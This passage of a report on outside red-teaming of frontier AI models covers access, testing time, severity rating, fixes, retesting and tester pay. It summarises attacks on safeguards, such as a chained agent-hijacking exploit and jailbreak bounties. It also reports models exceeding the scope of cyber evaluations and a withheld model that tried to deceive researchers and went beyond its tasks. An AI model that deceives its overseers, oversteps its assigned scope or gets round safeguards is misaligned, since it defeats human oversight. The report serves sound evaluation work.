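Among the 2026 models, GPT-5.5 has an unusually detailed public record of outside access, spread across its system card and OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI gave assessors early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The research organisation SecureBio and the US government's CAISI tested biological capabilities. CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular tested cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for sandbagging and deception. Gray Swan and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, looked for universal jailbreaks, while other outside red teamers attacked the cyber safeguards.

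Some assessors used a helpful-only model, and those who needed reasoning traces could see them. UK AISI again had access to safeguard prototypes and the monitors' reasoning. Its cyber tests included simulated networks with limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens (the short chunks of text that models process), far more than a person would use by typing questions into a test interface.

The two campaigns are hard to compare directly because OpenAI reported different things about them. For GPT-4o, it reported how many people took part in each phase, how many languages the group spoke and whether the testers had one turn or many. For GPT-5.5, it gave much more detail about the depth of access and the organisations involved, but it didn't give the total number of people, a schedule of phases or the languages the testers spoke.

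In one part of Anthropic's 2026 testing, nine biology experts and two chemistry experts red teamed Claude Opus 4.7 to test whether it could help with known weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's testing in this area covered several snapshots of the model, including helpful-only versions. The experts found the model good at combining published research, but weak at novel approaches and overconfident about whether some steps were feasible.

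### How long testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised the change as six months of tests for GPT-4 and only days for o3. The shorter testing time applied to outside groups as well as OpenAI's own safety staff, according to the technology site Windows Central. People involved told the Financial Times that testing had become less thorough. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

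Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed to the efficiency of automated tests. Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that a computer can repeat, and a lab does not need to rebuild its whole test suite for every model. But automation does little for an expert who needs a week to notice that a series of plausible answers adds up to a workable plan. If some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took two months to find, a few days could easily be too short for a stronger model.

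In the same report, a former technical employee called it bad practice to test a checkpoint that the company then continues to develop. OpenAI responded that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may well be true, but outsiders need some evidence of it, because a small amount of further training can change which requests a model refuses. The simplest evidence would be a short repeat of the most important tests on the final version. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave outside assessors the launch candidates as well as earlier checkpoints, which partly answers the criticism.

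METR was one of the organisations that tested o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's warning that it did the evaluation in a relatively short time and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores, so its result was a lower bound on what the model could do. A lab deciding whether a model is safe to release needs something closer to an upper bound.

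By 2026, the recorded access periods were longer than "days" but far shorter than six months. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release. OpenAI, for GPT-5.5, and Google DeepMind, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both chose the option for more than two weeks and up to three. OpenAI had given the same answer for GPT-5. These are maximums, so other evaluators may have had much less time. In its previous edition, the institute recorded that UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025. Anthropic released the model a week later.

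Two or three weeks is enough for an organisation to run ready-made tests, and for a panel of experts to work through some scenarios. It leaves little time for a trial that recruits novices and observes what they can do in a laboratory. Google DeepMind's risk assessment for its Gemini 3 models, for instance, drew on preliminary results from such a trial by Panoplia Laboratories.

Even when a lab grants early access, testers may lack the capacity to use it. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because it was short of capacity and prioritised a longer collaboration with OpenAI on the risks of automated AI research and loss of control. Few organisations can do this kind of work, and a lab that releases several models a year can overstretch them even if it allows plenty of time to test each model.

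The timing of testing also matters. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after broad internal deployment, when many teams at the company could already use the model for normal work. Meta's outside testers finished before that stage. The timing makes little difference to the risk of misuse by the public, but more to the risk that a model sabotages research or copies itself out of the company's systems, since it could do either without a public release. OpenAI acknowledged in the same survey that internal deployment becomes a meaningful risk once a model has strong cyber capabilities.

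Some outsiders get access only after release. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for pre-release testing in September 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* explains that the institute could still find problems later, but not in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. Anthropic had made such changes in response to findings from earlier tests.

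### How the labs compare

The Future of Life Institute's indicator on external testing is the most convenient comparison of the access outside testers get. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, compiles the indicator from system cards and the companies' own survey answers. The July 2026 edition has usable details for four companies.

| Company and model | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access | Query limits |
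|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Helpful-only model, with reasoning traces where needed | Two to three weeks | Above public limits, but capped |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model with relevant filters switched off | Two to three weeks | Above public limits, but capped |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Helpful-only model | Not given | Above public limits, but capped |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Pre-release checkpoints, with full reasoning traces | Not given | Not given |

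Google DeepMind switches off filters that act while the model is running, but the model can still refuse requests because it was trained to. A chemist testing Gemini may therefore get refusals that she would not get from a helpful-only GPT-5.5, and her results could understate Gemini's knowledge.

The remaining companies disclosed little. Z.ai said it commissioned no outside tests before releasing GLM-5, and the institute found no public mention of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral commissioning any. The system card for xAI's Grok 4.1 did not specify any.

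Changes in access have been mixed since the institute's previous edition, published in late 2025. Meta mentioned no outside testing for Llama 4, but for Muse Spark it reported providing a helpful-only model and named several testers. Google DeepMind's longest access period, however, fell from between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to between two and three. In the earlier edition, Z.ai reported that a Chinese state research academy had tested GLM-4.6 with no query limits. And xAI reported the longest access of any company, more than five weeks with a helpful-only or similarly unrestricted version of Grok 4, but did not name the evaluators. It is hard to give xAI much credit for this, since the value of long access depends on how good the testers are.

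None of the companies came near the top of the institute's scale. Above access to helpful-only models, the scale has a level for testers who can retrain the model without restrictions, and another for those who can read and change its weights or internal activations (the numbers that the model computes as it processes text). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists access to activations, reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards as examples of adequate access for outside evaluators. It also calls for adequate time, though the institute's summary gives no minimum number of days. The institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, with a C+, partly because of the range of its outside testing.

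### Security and the strength of the conclusions

The main argument for limiting access is security. A helpful-only version of a frontier model would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments, and wider access makes a leak more likely. Testers also produce dangerous information. Ahmad and colleagues point out that an unpublished jailbreak can help malicious actors if it leaks.

The models are a growing part of the problem. On 3 August 2026, UK AISI, a government institute, told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the scope of a routine cyber evaluation. It had identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving one or more models from another lab. The events happened on controlled networks built for the purpose. The misconfiguration at Irregular, described earlier, had also let models reach the internet. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and can find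 and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened control over who could use them.

Much of this risk depends on how a lab provides access. A tester who sends prompts to a model on the lab's own servers never has the weights, and the lab can end her access at any time. Many employees may also be using the model by then, as they were with GPT-5.5, so a few vetted assessors add little to the number of people who could leak something. This argument is strong for a biologist asking questions through an API, but weaker for cyber evaluations, in which the model has to act on computers, and for helpful-only models, which a sensible lab would restrict among its own staff too.

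The argument for more access is that limited access produces weak conclusions. If a tester with ordinary access, a request cap and two weeks fails to get a dangerous answer, the model may be safe, or she may have run out of time. The lab may still report that outside experts tested the model and found no serious problem. Readers will tend to take this as evidence that the model is safe, although it mostly reflects how hard the testers were able to look.

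Ahmad and colleagues argue that their four stages are enough for red teaming to assess the risks relevant to deployment, and that deeper access is more useful for other work, such as studying a model's internals or drawing out its full abilities. Testing the public product is realistic if attackers will have access to nothing else. But the product will have millions of users, and they won't have a two-week deadline. Safeguards can also fail after release, and the risk then depends on the model's underlying abilities.

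The industry also proposes matching access to risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of leading AI companies, suggests that targeted checks of a lab's own work may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, and that models near one might also benefit from outsiders applying their own methods. It adds that exact replication may be infeasible when it would reveal sensitive techniques or depend on infrastructure that a lab cannot securely share.

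Matching access to risk is sensible, since testers don't need a frontier model's weights to check whether it invents court cases. In practice, though, the lab itself first judges how close the model is to the threshold. If it underestimates the model in its own tests, it will give outsiders too little access to discover the mistake. A lab could reduce this problem by giving at least one outside organisation deep access to every major model, including those the lab considers harmless.

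UK AISI's access required OpenAI to do bespoke engineering for customisation and security. A lab can pay for that work for one or two institutes, but hardly for 100 individual experts. A lawyer or teacher in a red-teaming network will usually have to use a more ordinary version of the model, which should be enough for most of the questions she can answer.

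## How a campaign turns expert testing into evidence

A group of experts can produce thousands of conversations with a model in a few days. The lab then has to decide which ones show a real problem, how serious each problem is and whether to change anything before release. Labs publish little about how they do this. OpenAI's 2025 tests of ChatGPT Agent are a partial exception, because the company reported how many submissions the testers made and what it did with the worst of them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that 16 members of the Red Teaming Network, all with PhDs relevant to biosafety, tried to get past the product's biological safeguards before launch.

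The table shows the steps a finding goes through in a typical campaign. OpenAI hasn't reported how many findings drop out at each step, so the last column lists plausible ways a finding could be lost.

| Step | Who decides | How a finding could get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | Lab staff, sometimes with testers' advice | The instructions steer testers away from the problem |
| Testing and recording | The tester | She doesn't recognise the failure, or thinks it too minor to report |
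| Rating severity | The tester, then lab staff or a specialist | The rating falls just below the lab's threshold |
| Comparing with policy | Lab staff | The lab's rules allow the answer or don't cover it |
| Fixing | The lab's engineers and managers | The fix stops the reported prompt but not a close variant |
| Retesting | Lab staff, sometimes with outsiders | Nobody repeats the attack on the final version |
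| Deciding on release | The lab's leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | The summary omits the detail that made the finding serious |

### Open-ended and structured instructions

When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions. Ahmad and colleagues explain that for more structured tests, OpenAI may decide in advance which areas and threat models to test and ask for findings in a set format.

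The GPT-4o testers had a fairly open brief, which included exploring what the model could do and looking for new risks. The ChatGPT Agent testers had a narrower one. Each chose a scoring rubric based on one of the routes to biological harm in OpenAI's threat model and tried to get the highest score.

A rubric makes results easier to compare, but a tester chasing a high score has little reason to investigate something strange that would earn no points. OpenAI partly addressed this by letting testers flag conversations they considered safe but worth a second look. They flagged 69, including 25 in which the model was too cautious about harmless biology.

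A lab can also agree on its scoring rules before anyone starts testing. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) recommend this in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, based on their work at Scale AI. Their plan for cyber tests covers eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. They argue that without written rules, two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether it shows a problem at all. A lab that writes the rules after seeing the results may also be tempted, perhaps without noticing, to choose rules that its model passes.

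### The record of a finding

A record like the one the housing lawyer wrote works well for a single bad answer, but less well when the harm builds up over a long conversation or when the model acts through other software. Ahmad and colleagues therefore expect records to change.

The ChatGPT Agent testers could attach several conversations to one submission if they thought the conversations were unsafe together. In the earlier election example, the consultant might ask for a list of pensioners' worries in one conversation, short messages in another and a posting schedule in a third. A reviewer who saw only one of these would probably think it was ordinary campaign work.

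The record also needs enough detail for someone other than the tester to reproduce the failure. When someone reports a flaw in ChatGPT Agent after launch, OpenAI's staff may check that a jailbreak is reproducible and that the company's systems missed it. To do this, they need to know which model version and settings the tester used.

Rare failures are easy to miss here. If a prompt produces a bad answer once in 50 tries, an engineer who tries it five times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may then close the report. The best protection is a complete recording of the original conversation.

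### Rating severity

The specialist testers made 179 submissions about ChatGPT Agent, including 110 that they believed were unsafe. OpenAI scored the submissions with guidance from a subject expert, and 16 exceeded its internal thresholds for biological risk. So at least 94 of the submissions that the testers believed were unsafe did not exceed the thresholds.

That may be reasonable, since an answer can break a rule without bringing anyone much closer to a weapon. But OpenAI did not publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether they were sensible or too high.

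Scale AI's method for cyber misuse is more transparent. Oathout and colleagues score the user's request separately from the model's response. Graders score the request before they read the response, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then judge how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. Working code, for example, brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user no longer has to write the code and only has to aim it at a target.

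The two scores together give a rating of critical, high or medium. For example, a working tool that scans for weaknesses is a medium finding if the user asked to check her own code, and a critical one if she named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

This seems better than asking testers for a general impression of danger, though it still relies partly on what users say about themselves. Graders are supposed to ignore cover stories, such as a claim to be a professional security tester, but a criminal can also claim to own the code.

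### When raters disagree

Even careful raters disagree about severity. *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people from language models, measured agreement among four annotators who rated its prompts. It used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.86 for the type of disability involved, 0.63 for whether a prompt was harmful, and only 0.43 to 0.56 for the different aspects of severity.

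The annotators largely agreed on which categories of harm were worse, with a correlation of 0.99 between their rankings. However, one annotator's typical rating was 2 and another's was 4. A lab can therefore trust an expert's ranking of problems more than whether a particular score crosses a threshold, although labs tend to use thresholds to decide what to fix.

Annotators agreed less when they labelled the models' responses as harmful or safe. In *DisaBench*, pairs of annotators disagreed about 143 of 525 responses. They agreed on the other 382 and labelled 17.5% of those harmful. A fifth person then settled the disputes, calling 57 of the responses harmful and 86 safe, which brought the overall rate to 23.6%. The same 525 responses would have given a rate of about 13% if the researchers had counted every disputed response as safe, or 40% if they had counted every one as harmful.

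Some of this disagreement comes from vague definitions. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) studied harmful programming requests. Three researchers discussed the labels, wrote fuller definitions and picked examples before independently rating 1,000 responses, and their alpha was 0.95. The discussion may not explain the whole difference, because programming may be easier to judge than disability and these raters were colleagues, but an hour spent on definitions adds little work to a campaign.

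Raters can also share a definition but weigh its parts differently. One may focus on whether the model did what the user requested, and another on whether the answer could cause harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) uses different annotation rules for different subjects. For weapons or hacking, an answer counts as harmful if it gives steps, even if they wouldn't work. For fake news, the answer must have a plausible harmful consequence. Either standard is defensible, but if a lab mixes them without saying so, its results will be hard to interpret.

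A lack of expertise makes ratings even less reliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that rewording a dangerous prompt without changing its meaning could move harm ratings by 100 points. This supports using domain experts as raters as well as attackers.

Testers may not be the best judges of their own findings. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) excluded participants' ratings of responses to their own prompts to avoid bias. Even so, raters disagreed noticeably about one model's most harmful answers. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a follow-up covering eight model releases, found generally strong agreement, with most disagreements being a single step on the scale. A one-step difference can still lose a finding if the lab's threshold lies between the two ratings. It would be sensible to have a second expert rate every finding near the threshold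 without seeing the first rating.

### Comparing findings with policy

After a campaign, OpenAI's staff check whether its existing policies cover each example and, if so, whether the example breaks them. Ahmad and colleagues write that if no policy applies, the lab has to decide whether to create one or change how it wants the model to behave.

Suppose a tester in the election example gets the model to write that a polling station has closed when it hasn't. A rule against deceiving voters would cover this, and the lab could treat it as a failure. Another tester gets 500 messages about long queues, all true, each addressed to a different group of the rival's supporters. The consultant's aim is the same, but the lab may have no rule against accurate messages about queues. The lab could write one, although a careless rule would also stop an election office from warning voters about delays. It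 could also leave the model unchanged and rely on account monitoring.

The lab makes this choice, and the tester may disagree because, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, outside testers and the company can have different expectations of safe behaviour. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI said that it either fixed each of the 16 submissions above its thresholds or decided on manual review that the content was allowed. It didn't say how many fell into each group. The allowed ones need explanation, since they had scored high enough to count as a biological risk. Perhaps the rubric had overstated the danger, but a sentence on each type of case would have made the decision easier to judge.

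Testers may notice useful things unrelated to harmful content, such as that a model understands some accents less well or that its answers are annoying. A campaign organised entirely around policy violations would have no obvious place to record them.

### Fixes and retests

The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) work on OpenAI's biological safeguards is the clearest recent case of outsiders changing a release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the work began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked them again. The teams met about once a week.

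UK AISI's attacks led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies. It also trained some of its classifiers, the models that sort content into categories such as safe and unsafe, to deal with weaknesses UK AISI found. One group of flaws lay in the product's configuration and let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone would probably have missed these flaws.

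The US government's CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent after its release. At first its experts thought attackers couldn't exploit them because of other protections in the product. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks an AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where she had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

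If CAISI had stopped at its first assessment, a low severity rating would have seemed correct. A lab should therefore keep findings that look harmless and check from time to time whether a new finding makes them dangerous.

Retesting shows whether a fix works, but it is harder to learn how many other flaws remain. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, argued that after OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities testers had found in its safeguards, it was unclear how hard it would be to find more.

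Towards the end of its work, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find attacks that worked against the full system. Developing these attacks set off so many moderation flags that a real attacker would probably have lost their account. FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which bypassed some but not all of the defences. It considered the product more resistant than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

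These results are encouraging, but they don't include the number requested in the critique. A lab could get closer by bringing in new testers after the last fix and recording how many hours they need to find the next serious flaw. If the time rises from five hours to 200 over several rounds, the safeguards have probably improved.

A model may also need retesting when it hasn't changed. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists changes to infrastructure, application code and threats as possible reasons for another red-team assessment.

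### Expert prompts as automated tests

An expert testing campaign is too expensive to repeat each time a lab adjusts a model, but the lab can keep the experts' prompts and rerun them automatically. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, calls red-teaming data the "seeds" of a more thorough evaluation.

In 2023, OpenAI used experts' open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 to build a larger set of prompts. The experts had found gaps involving misleading pictures, sexually explicit content and images of self-harm. OpenAI chose some of these areas and had GPT-4 generate requests similar to the experts' prompts.

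In ChatGPT, a language model received users' requests for DALL-E 3 and could refuse them or rewrite them before passing them on. OpenAI ran the enlarged set of prompts through this model, and a classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether it had refused or sufficiently rewritten every request that broke the rules. OpenAI could then repeat the test whenever it changed the system.

The variants in such a test can be too similar to the seeds or too easy. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) includes an example from a related test of whether the system would draw public figures. OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 prompts asking for them. An early version of DALL·E 3 produced public figures in 2.5% of the images, and the launch version in none. OpenAI also tried 500 prompts from early users that it had previously found likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% of the results still showed one.

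The safeguards blocked every synthetic prompt but missed some of the users' prompts. This may be because the users' prompts asked for public figures less explicitly, and a description is harder to block than a name. A lab that ran only the synthetic test would not have found these failures.

A filter for sexual images showed an even larger gap. OpenAI scored the filter on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. The first version scored 98.4 on a benchmark labelled as red-team data but only 63.7 on data from early users. After several improvements, the score on early-user data rose to 85.1 while the red-team score rose only to 98.8, so almost none of the progress would have shown up on the red-team benchmark.

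However, expert prompts aren't always easier for a model to handle safely. In 2025, OpenAI turned prompts from biosafety specialists into a test for ChatGPT Agent. Without the surrounding filters, the model responded safely to 87.9% of them, compared with 96.9% of a filtered set of risky prompts that resembled normal traffic. A lab needs both kinds of test because it can't know in advance which will expose more failures.

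A campaign also needs to check its automated grader. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, compared an AI grader with two domain experts on 100 dialogues. It describes their 78% to 87% agreement as strong alignment, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

Two graders can agree often by chance. If each calls 90% of answers harmful at random, they will agree 82% of the time. *What Counts as Attack Success?* recommends comparing an automated grader with a small sample labelled by people, and reporting the labellers' relevant expertise. OpenAI calls such a labelled set a "golden set" and says domain experts usually do the labelling.

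Even a good automated test becomes less useful as models improve. By 2025, OpenAI's recent models were scoring nearly perfectly on its standard test of disallowed content, so the company built a harder one. A lab can keep an old test to check whether old problems have returned, but a high score on it is little evidence about new problems.

### GPT-4o and the user's voice

An odd observation in the 2024 tests of GPT-4o led to both a safeguard and a test. The Decoder described a rare case of voice imitation in which the model shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's.

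OpenAI had to decide how to classify the problem. Voice imitation can help with fraud, but the tester hadn't asked for it and nobody had tried to deceive anyone. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the desired behaviour also depended on user experience, because people expect an assistant to keep the same voice.

OpenAI trained the model on examples that used approved voices. It also built a classifier that checks the output as the model speaks and blocks it if the voice doesn't match the selected one. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal tests. The tests included recordings in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, as well as other synthetic and human voices.

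The model could still imitate a user, but OpenAI had reduced the risk by ending the conversation when a detector flagged an imitation. About 4% of the detector's alarms in English were false, and 5% in other languages, so it sometimes cut off harmless conversations.

This finding could easily have been missed. It was rare, and a structured test of harmful speech might have had no category for it. The problem was in the sound, so a transcript would have shown nothing unusual.

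### If testers find nothing

Suppose a campaign has 30 experts who each work for five hours and send 20 prompts an hour. Together they make 30 × 5 × 20 = 3,000 attempts. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, by the formula used earlier for jailbreaks.

The campaign would be much less likely to catch a rarer failure, with about a 3% chance of catching one that occurs once in 100,000 attempts. If users then made ten million similar requests, they would encounter that failure about 100 times.

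OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards in 2025. At 20 prompts an hour, 5,000 hours would be 100,000 attempts, enough to raise the chance of seeing the rarer failure to 63%.

These figures are too optimistic, because experts' attempts aren't independent. A tester with a promising idea will usually spend her next few prompts on variations of it. If a filter blocks the idea, it will probably block most of the variations too. If every ten prompts count as only one independent attempt, the 3,000 attempts amount to 300, and the chance of seeing the one-in-1,000 failure falls from 95% to 26%. The experts also share instructions and may have similar training, which makes their ideas overlap.

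The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every failure they see. If they notice only half, the original 95% falls to 78%, even if the attempts are independent.

A more basic problem is that the attempts aren't a random sample of how people will use the model. If a failure appears only in Tagalog and no tester writes in Tagalog, the campaign can't find it, however many attempts it includes. Users will also try things that didn't exist during the test, such as a jailbreak published a month later.

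Expert testing can also overstate how often a model fails. Experts deliberately look for weak points, so they may see failures far more often than ordinary users would. A 5% failure rate in their attempts doesn't mean that 5% of public conversations will go wrong.

If 3,000 independent attempts drawn at random from real use produced no failures, that would support the claim that the failure rate was below about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Expert attempts aren't a random sample of real use, so finding no failures among them doesn't support any such limit. OpenAI similarly told the standards agency in 2024 that red teaming alone doesn't quantify how likely a model is to produce harmful content, or how severe a risk is.

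To measure how much a model helps people, a lab needs to compare their performance with and without it. In an early study of biological risk, OpenAI randomly gave half the participants access to GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. For ChatGPT Agent, it had people without a background in biology take two one-hour quizzes, one with the product and one with ordinary resources such as search engines. Members of the Red Teaming Network without biosafety backgrounds tried the method first. Such studies can estimate the model's effect only on the tasks the researchers chose.

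### The release decision

Findings from a campaign eventually reach people who can delay or change a release. OpenAI said in 2024 that these findings may help its leaders decide whether to release a feature, how to stage the release and whether the safeguards work.

OpenAI staff wrote an internal report on ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards, and OpenAI left details that would have helped attackers out of the public version. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group used the internal report in concluding that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI did not describe any role for the outside testers in that decision. It had said in the DALL-E 3 system card that taking part in red teaming was not an endorsement of its release plans.

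Outsiders' findings improved the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, but OpenAI didn't report that the findings delayed either launch. In the most prominent recent cases of a lab holding back a model, the reported reasons came from inside the company. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) attributed the decision to internal testing, in which the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

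Two months later, Anthropic postponed its latest model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found its misuse classifiers "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Outside testers may have contributed to that judgement, but Amodei did not credit them in the explanation CyberScoop reported.

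## Pay and the burden on testers

Outside testers have little say over a release, so they mostly get money and early access to the model in return for their work. The pay for testing GPT-4 was modest. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*. Each tester had spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

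At that rate, a tester made between $1,000 and $4,000. If all 50 or so testers had the same terms, OpenAI spent at most about $200,000 on their time, which is very little for a company preparing its most important product.

OpenAI later promised to pay members of its Red Teaming Network for their projects, but gave no rate. Someone who worked the suggested minimum of five hours a year would have earned $500 at the GPT-4 rate, so it is unlikely that many experts joined mainly for the money.

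### Pay for time

Testers paid by the hour earn the same whatever they find. This suits open-ended testing, where nobody knows beforehand which findings will matter. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi, and told Murgia that it made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi. A prize for breaking the model's safeguards would not have rewarded that finding.

A tester paid for agreed hours has no financial reason to continue once they run out, even if she has just noticed something odd. She also depends on the lab for her next project. A few thousand dollars is unlikely to sway a law professor, but it could matter to a PhD student or a freelancer. Murgia's interviewees included professors, PhD students and a community college teacher.

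### Contracts, credits and refusing payment

Organisations usually have larger sums at stake. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it offers all its third-party assessors either direct payment or subsidised use of its models, for instance through API credits. Some assessors decline, depending on their philosophy. OpenAI added that payment never depends on the results.

That rule matters, because an assessor who earned more for a reassuring report would be almost useless. But assessors still have an interest in winning the next contract. Haize Labs red teamed GPT-4o, and its chief executive, Leonard Tang, said in Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* that he helped found the company partly because models needed a tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". He also said that OpenAI had paid for the GPT-4o work and that Anthropic was another customer.

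Tang may well be sincere. A firm with several labs as customers risks less by annoying one of them than a firm with a single customer does. But if all its customers are labs, none of them is paying it to give the public bad news. A fixed contract also rewards a firm for delivering the agreed tests on time, and a surprising result that needs another three weeks of work cuts into its profit.

METR is stricter about funding. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from frontier lab employees. Its money comes mostly from philanthropy, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. But it does use a significant amount of free model access from the companies, for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

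Free access makes an assessor less dependent on a lab than a fee would, because it doesn't fund anyone's salary. If a lab stopped providing free access, METR could buy access to a public model, but not early access to an unreleased one. Even an assessor that refuses all payment therefore risks losing early access if it offends a lab, and that access may be worth more than a fee to an organisation whose purpose is to test new models.

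Credits are also useless to many individual experts. They encourage large numbers of automated tests, which suits an organisation with engineers, but a housing lawyer can't use them as income. Unrestricted research gifts, such as Microsoft's, protect independence but don't reward testing.

People can refuse a lab's money only if they have other income. A proposal in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for assessments unpredictable and insufficient, and suggests that the frontier companies pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, would provide the initial capital. An assessor paid from this fund would have less reason to please any particular lab. But the companies would still share an interest in assessors who don't slow them all down, so people from outside the industry would need to choose who gets the money.

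### Prizes for successful attacks

Labs publish their prizes much more readily than their hourly rates, and the largest prizes have grown. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in its first bounty on unreleased safeguards. It offered up to $25,000 when it tested a later version of the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its ongoing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 and gives participants free use of a model for testing.

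For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) offered a top prize of $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on biological questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got the model to answer all the questions using several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top prize to $50,000 and made the competition a continuing private programme. Its public bounty for other safety problems seems to pay far less, with a maximum of $7,500 according to Briefly's news summary, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

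Prizes can buy a lot of effort for little money. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public challenge to get past a set of filters on eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic announced $30,000 in prizes on the third day and later paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

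That works out at about $15 per hour of testing. At the GPT-4 rate, the same hours would have cost $370,000. Only the winners were paid, as competition entrants generally expect. In an earlier two-month bounty, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of the filters, and none found the universal jailbreak that would have earned the top reward.

A busy professional has poor odds of winning enough to justify her time. If she could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, she would need at least an 8% chance of winning the $50,000 prize for 40 hours on OpenAI's biology bounty to make financial sense. Prizes will therefore tend to attract people who enjoy jailbreaking, are unusually good at it, or have plenty of free time, and are unlikely to attract someone like a hospital pharmacist.

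Bounty hunters have the opposite bias to contractors, because they gain by showing that the lab's defences failed. This bias is useful, but the lab still decides what counts as a failure. Anthropic judges submissions by its own criteria, and OpenAI decides whether to give smaller awards for partial successes. Neither programme would pay a microbiologist for noticing that a model gives dangerously careless advice about laboratory safety in response to an innocent question.

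Paying only the first winner also gives testers good reason to keep half-finished attacks from their rivals. OpenAI's 2025 and April 2026 biology bounties worked this way, so someone who found a different jailbreak a day after the winner couldn't claim the main prize, even though the later jailbreak might have been just as dangerous. Anthropic's current programme pays for each novel universal jailbreak, which seems clearly better. For expert testing, a lab could also combine an hourly rate with a modest bonus for serious findings, so that testers are paid while they explore but have some reason to persist.

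### The Sora protest

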